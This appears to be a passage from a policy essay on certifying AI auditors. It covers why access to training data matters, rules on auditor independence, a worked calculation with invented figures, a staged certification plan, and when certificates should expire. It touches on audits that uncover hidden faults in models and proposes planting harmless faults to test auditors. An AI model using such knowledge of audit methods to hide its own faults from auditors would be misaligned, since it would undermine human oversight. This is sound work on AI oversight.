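A skilled auditor can still produce a weak audit without enough access to the model and its training data. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the only team that failed was the one without access to the training data. With only four teams, the failure could have reflected a difference in skill, but the three successful teams all relied on finding relevant training data. At the AI Security Institute, methods that used only a model's answers also largely failed, and the more promising ones needed deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

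An auditor's independence affects what happens after it finds something. Many assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend on the companies they assess, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm whose only income was equal fees from five AI developers would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a higher limit may therefore be necessary, and they want new ways to pay auditors. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit.

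A simple calculation shows why certifying skill may do less than buyers hope. Suppose an auditor finds 80% of the serious faults that are visible with the access provided, the access exposes half of all serious faults, and the auditor reports 90% of findings without softening them. The share of serious faults that reach the reader is

.80 × .50 × .90 = 36%.

Raising the auditor's skill to 90% increases the share of faults reported to about 41%, while raising access to 90% instead increases it to 65%. The numbers are invented, but poor access limits even a perfect auditor, who would report only 45% of the faults in this example.

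Certificates should therefore cover competence only. Separate rules should cover payment, shareholdings and jobs at the audited company. The audit report should describe what access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a developer refuses access without a good reason.

### From a job analysis to performance data

A certifying body does not have to settle every question before it starts, but it should collect evidence in an order that lets it correct mistakes. One possible sequence is:

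| Stage | What the certifying body does | When it can go on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Job analysis | Surveys each speciality separately and links tasks to skills | Employers and people who rely on audits confirm that no major task is missing |
| 2. Trial exams | Gives written and planted-fault exams to beginners and experienced auditors | Scores are consistent, and experienced auditors do clearly better |
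| 3. Provisional certificates | Certifies those who pass, for a limited time, and keeps everyone's scores | Enough people have passed and failed to compare |
| 4. Follow-up | Compares scores with the quality of later audits | The exam predicts at least some important part of the work |
| 5. Revision | Removes parts that predict nothing and adjusts the pass mark | The revised exam works with new candidates |

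Work on the first stage has begun in the UK, where the government has launched the consortium it promised in its roadmap, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. techUK's *One year on* describes the skills framework as "emerging" and sets out plans to test it against practitioners' experience. That test would be a good time to collect ratings of tasks and of the skills each one needs.

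In the second stage, experienced auditors may do better for reasons unrelated to skill, such as familiarity with the exam's software. A practice session for everyone would reduce that advantage. The certificate should remain optional until the end of the fourth stage, so that people who fail can still be compared with people who pass.

Waiting for real incidents would make the follow-up slow. Instead, a developer could agree to hide a harmless fault in the copy of a model that an auditor examines. Auditors would know that this sometimes happens, but not when. Three hidden faults per auditor would be too few to judge any one auditor, but data from several hundred auditors could show whether those with high exam scores find more faults. Repeating a random sample of audits would check for mistakes in reasoning and reporting that planted faults don't reveal.

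Certificates also need expiry dates. Groves and colleagues cite the example of British toxicologists on a professional register, who renew every five years, but five years is too long for AI. Suppose 20% of an auditor's tasks change each year. After two years, 64% of the original tasks would remain, and after five years, 33%. The certifying body can measure the true rate by repeating a short version of the task survey every year. It could then set certificates to expire when, for instance, less than 60% of the work would still match the exam.

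Different parts of a certification can expire at different times. The part covering statistics and ethics might last five years, while an endorsement in testing AI agents might last one. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, and endorsements could work the same way. If a new kind of model made an established testing method unreliable, holders would have a few months to pass a short exercise in finding new faults. Attending a course would not be enough, because it would not show whether they could still find faults.
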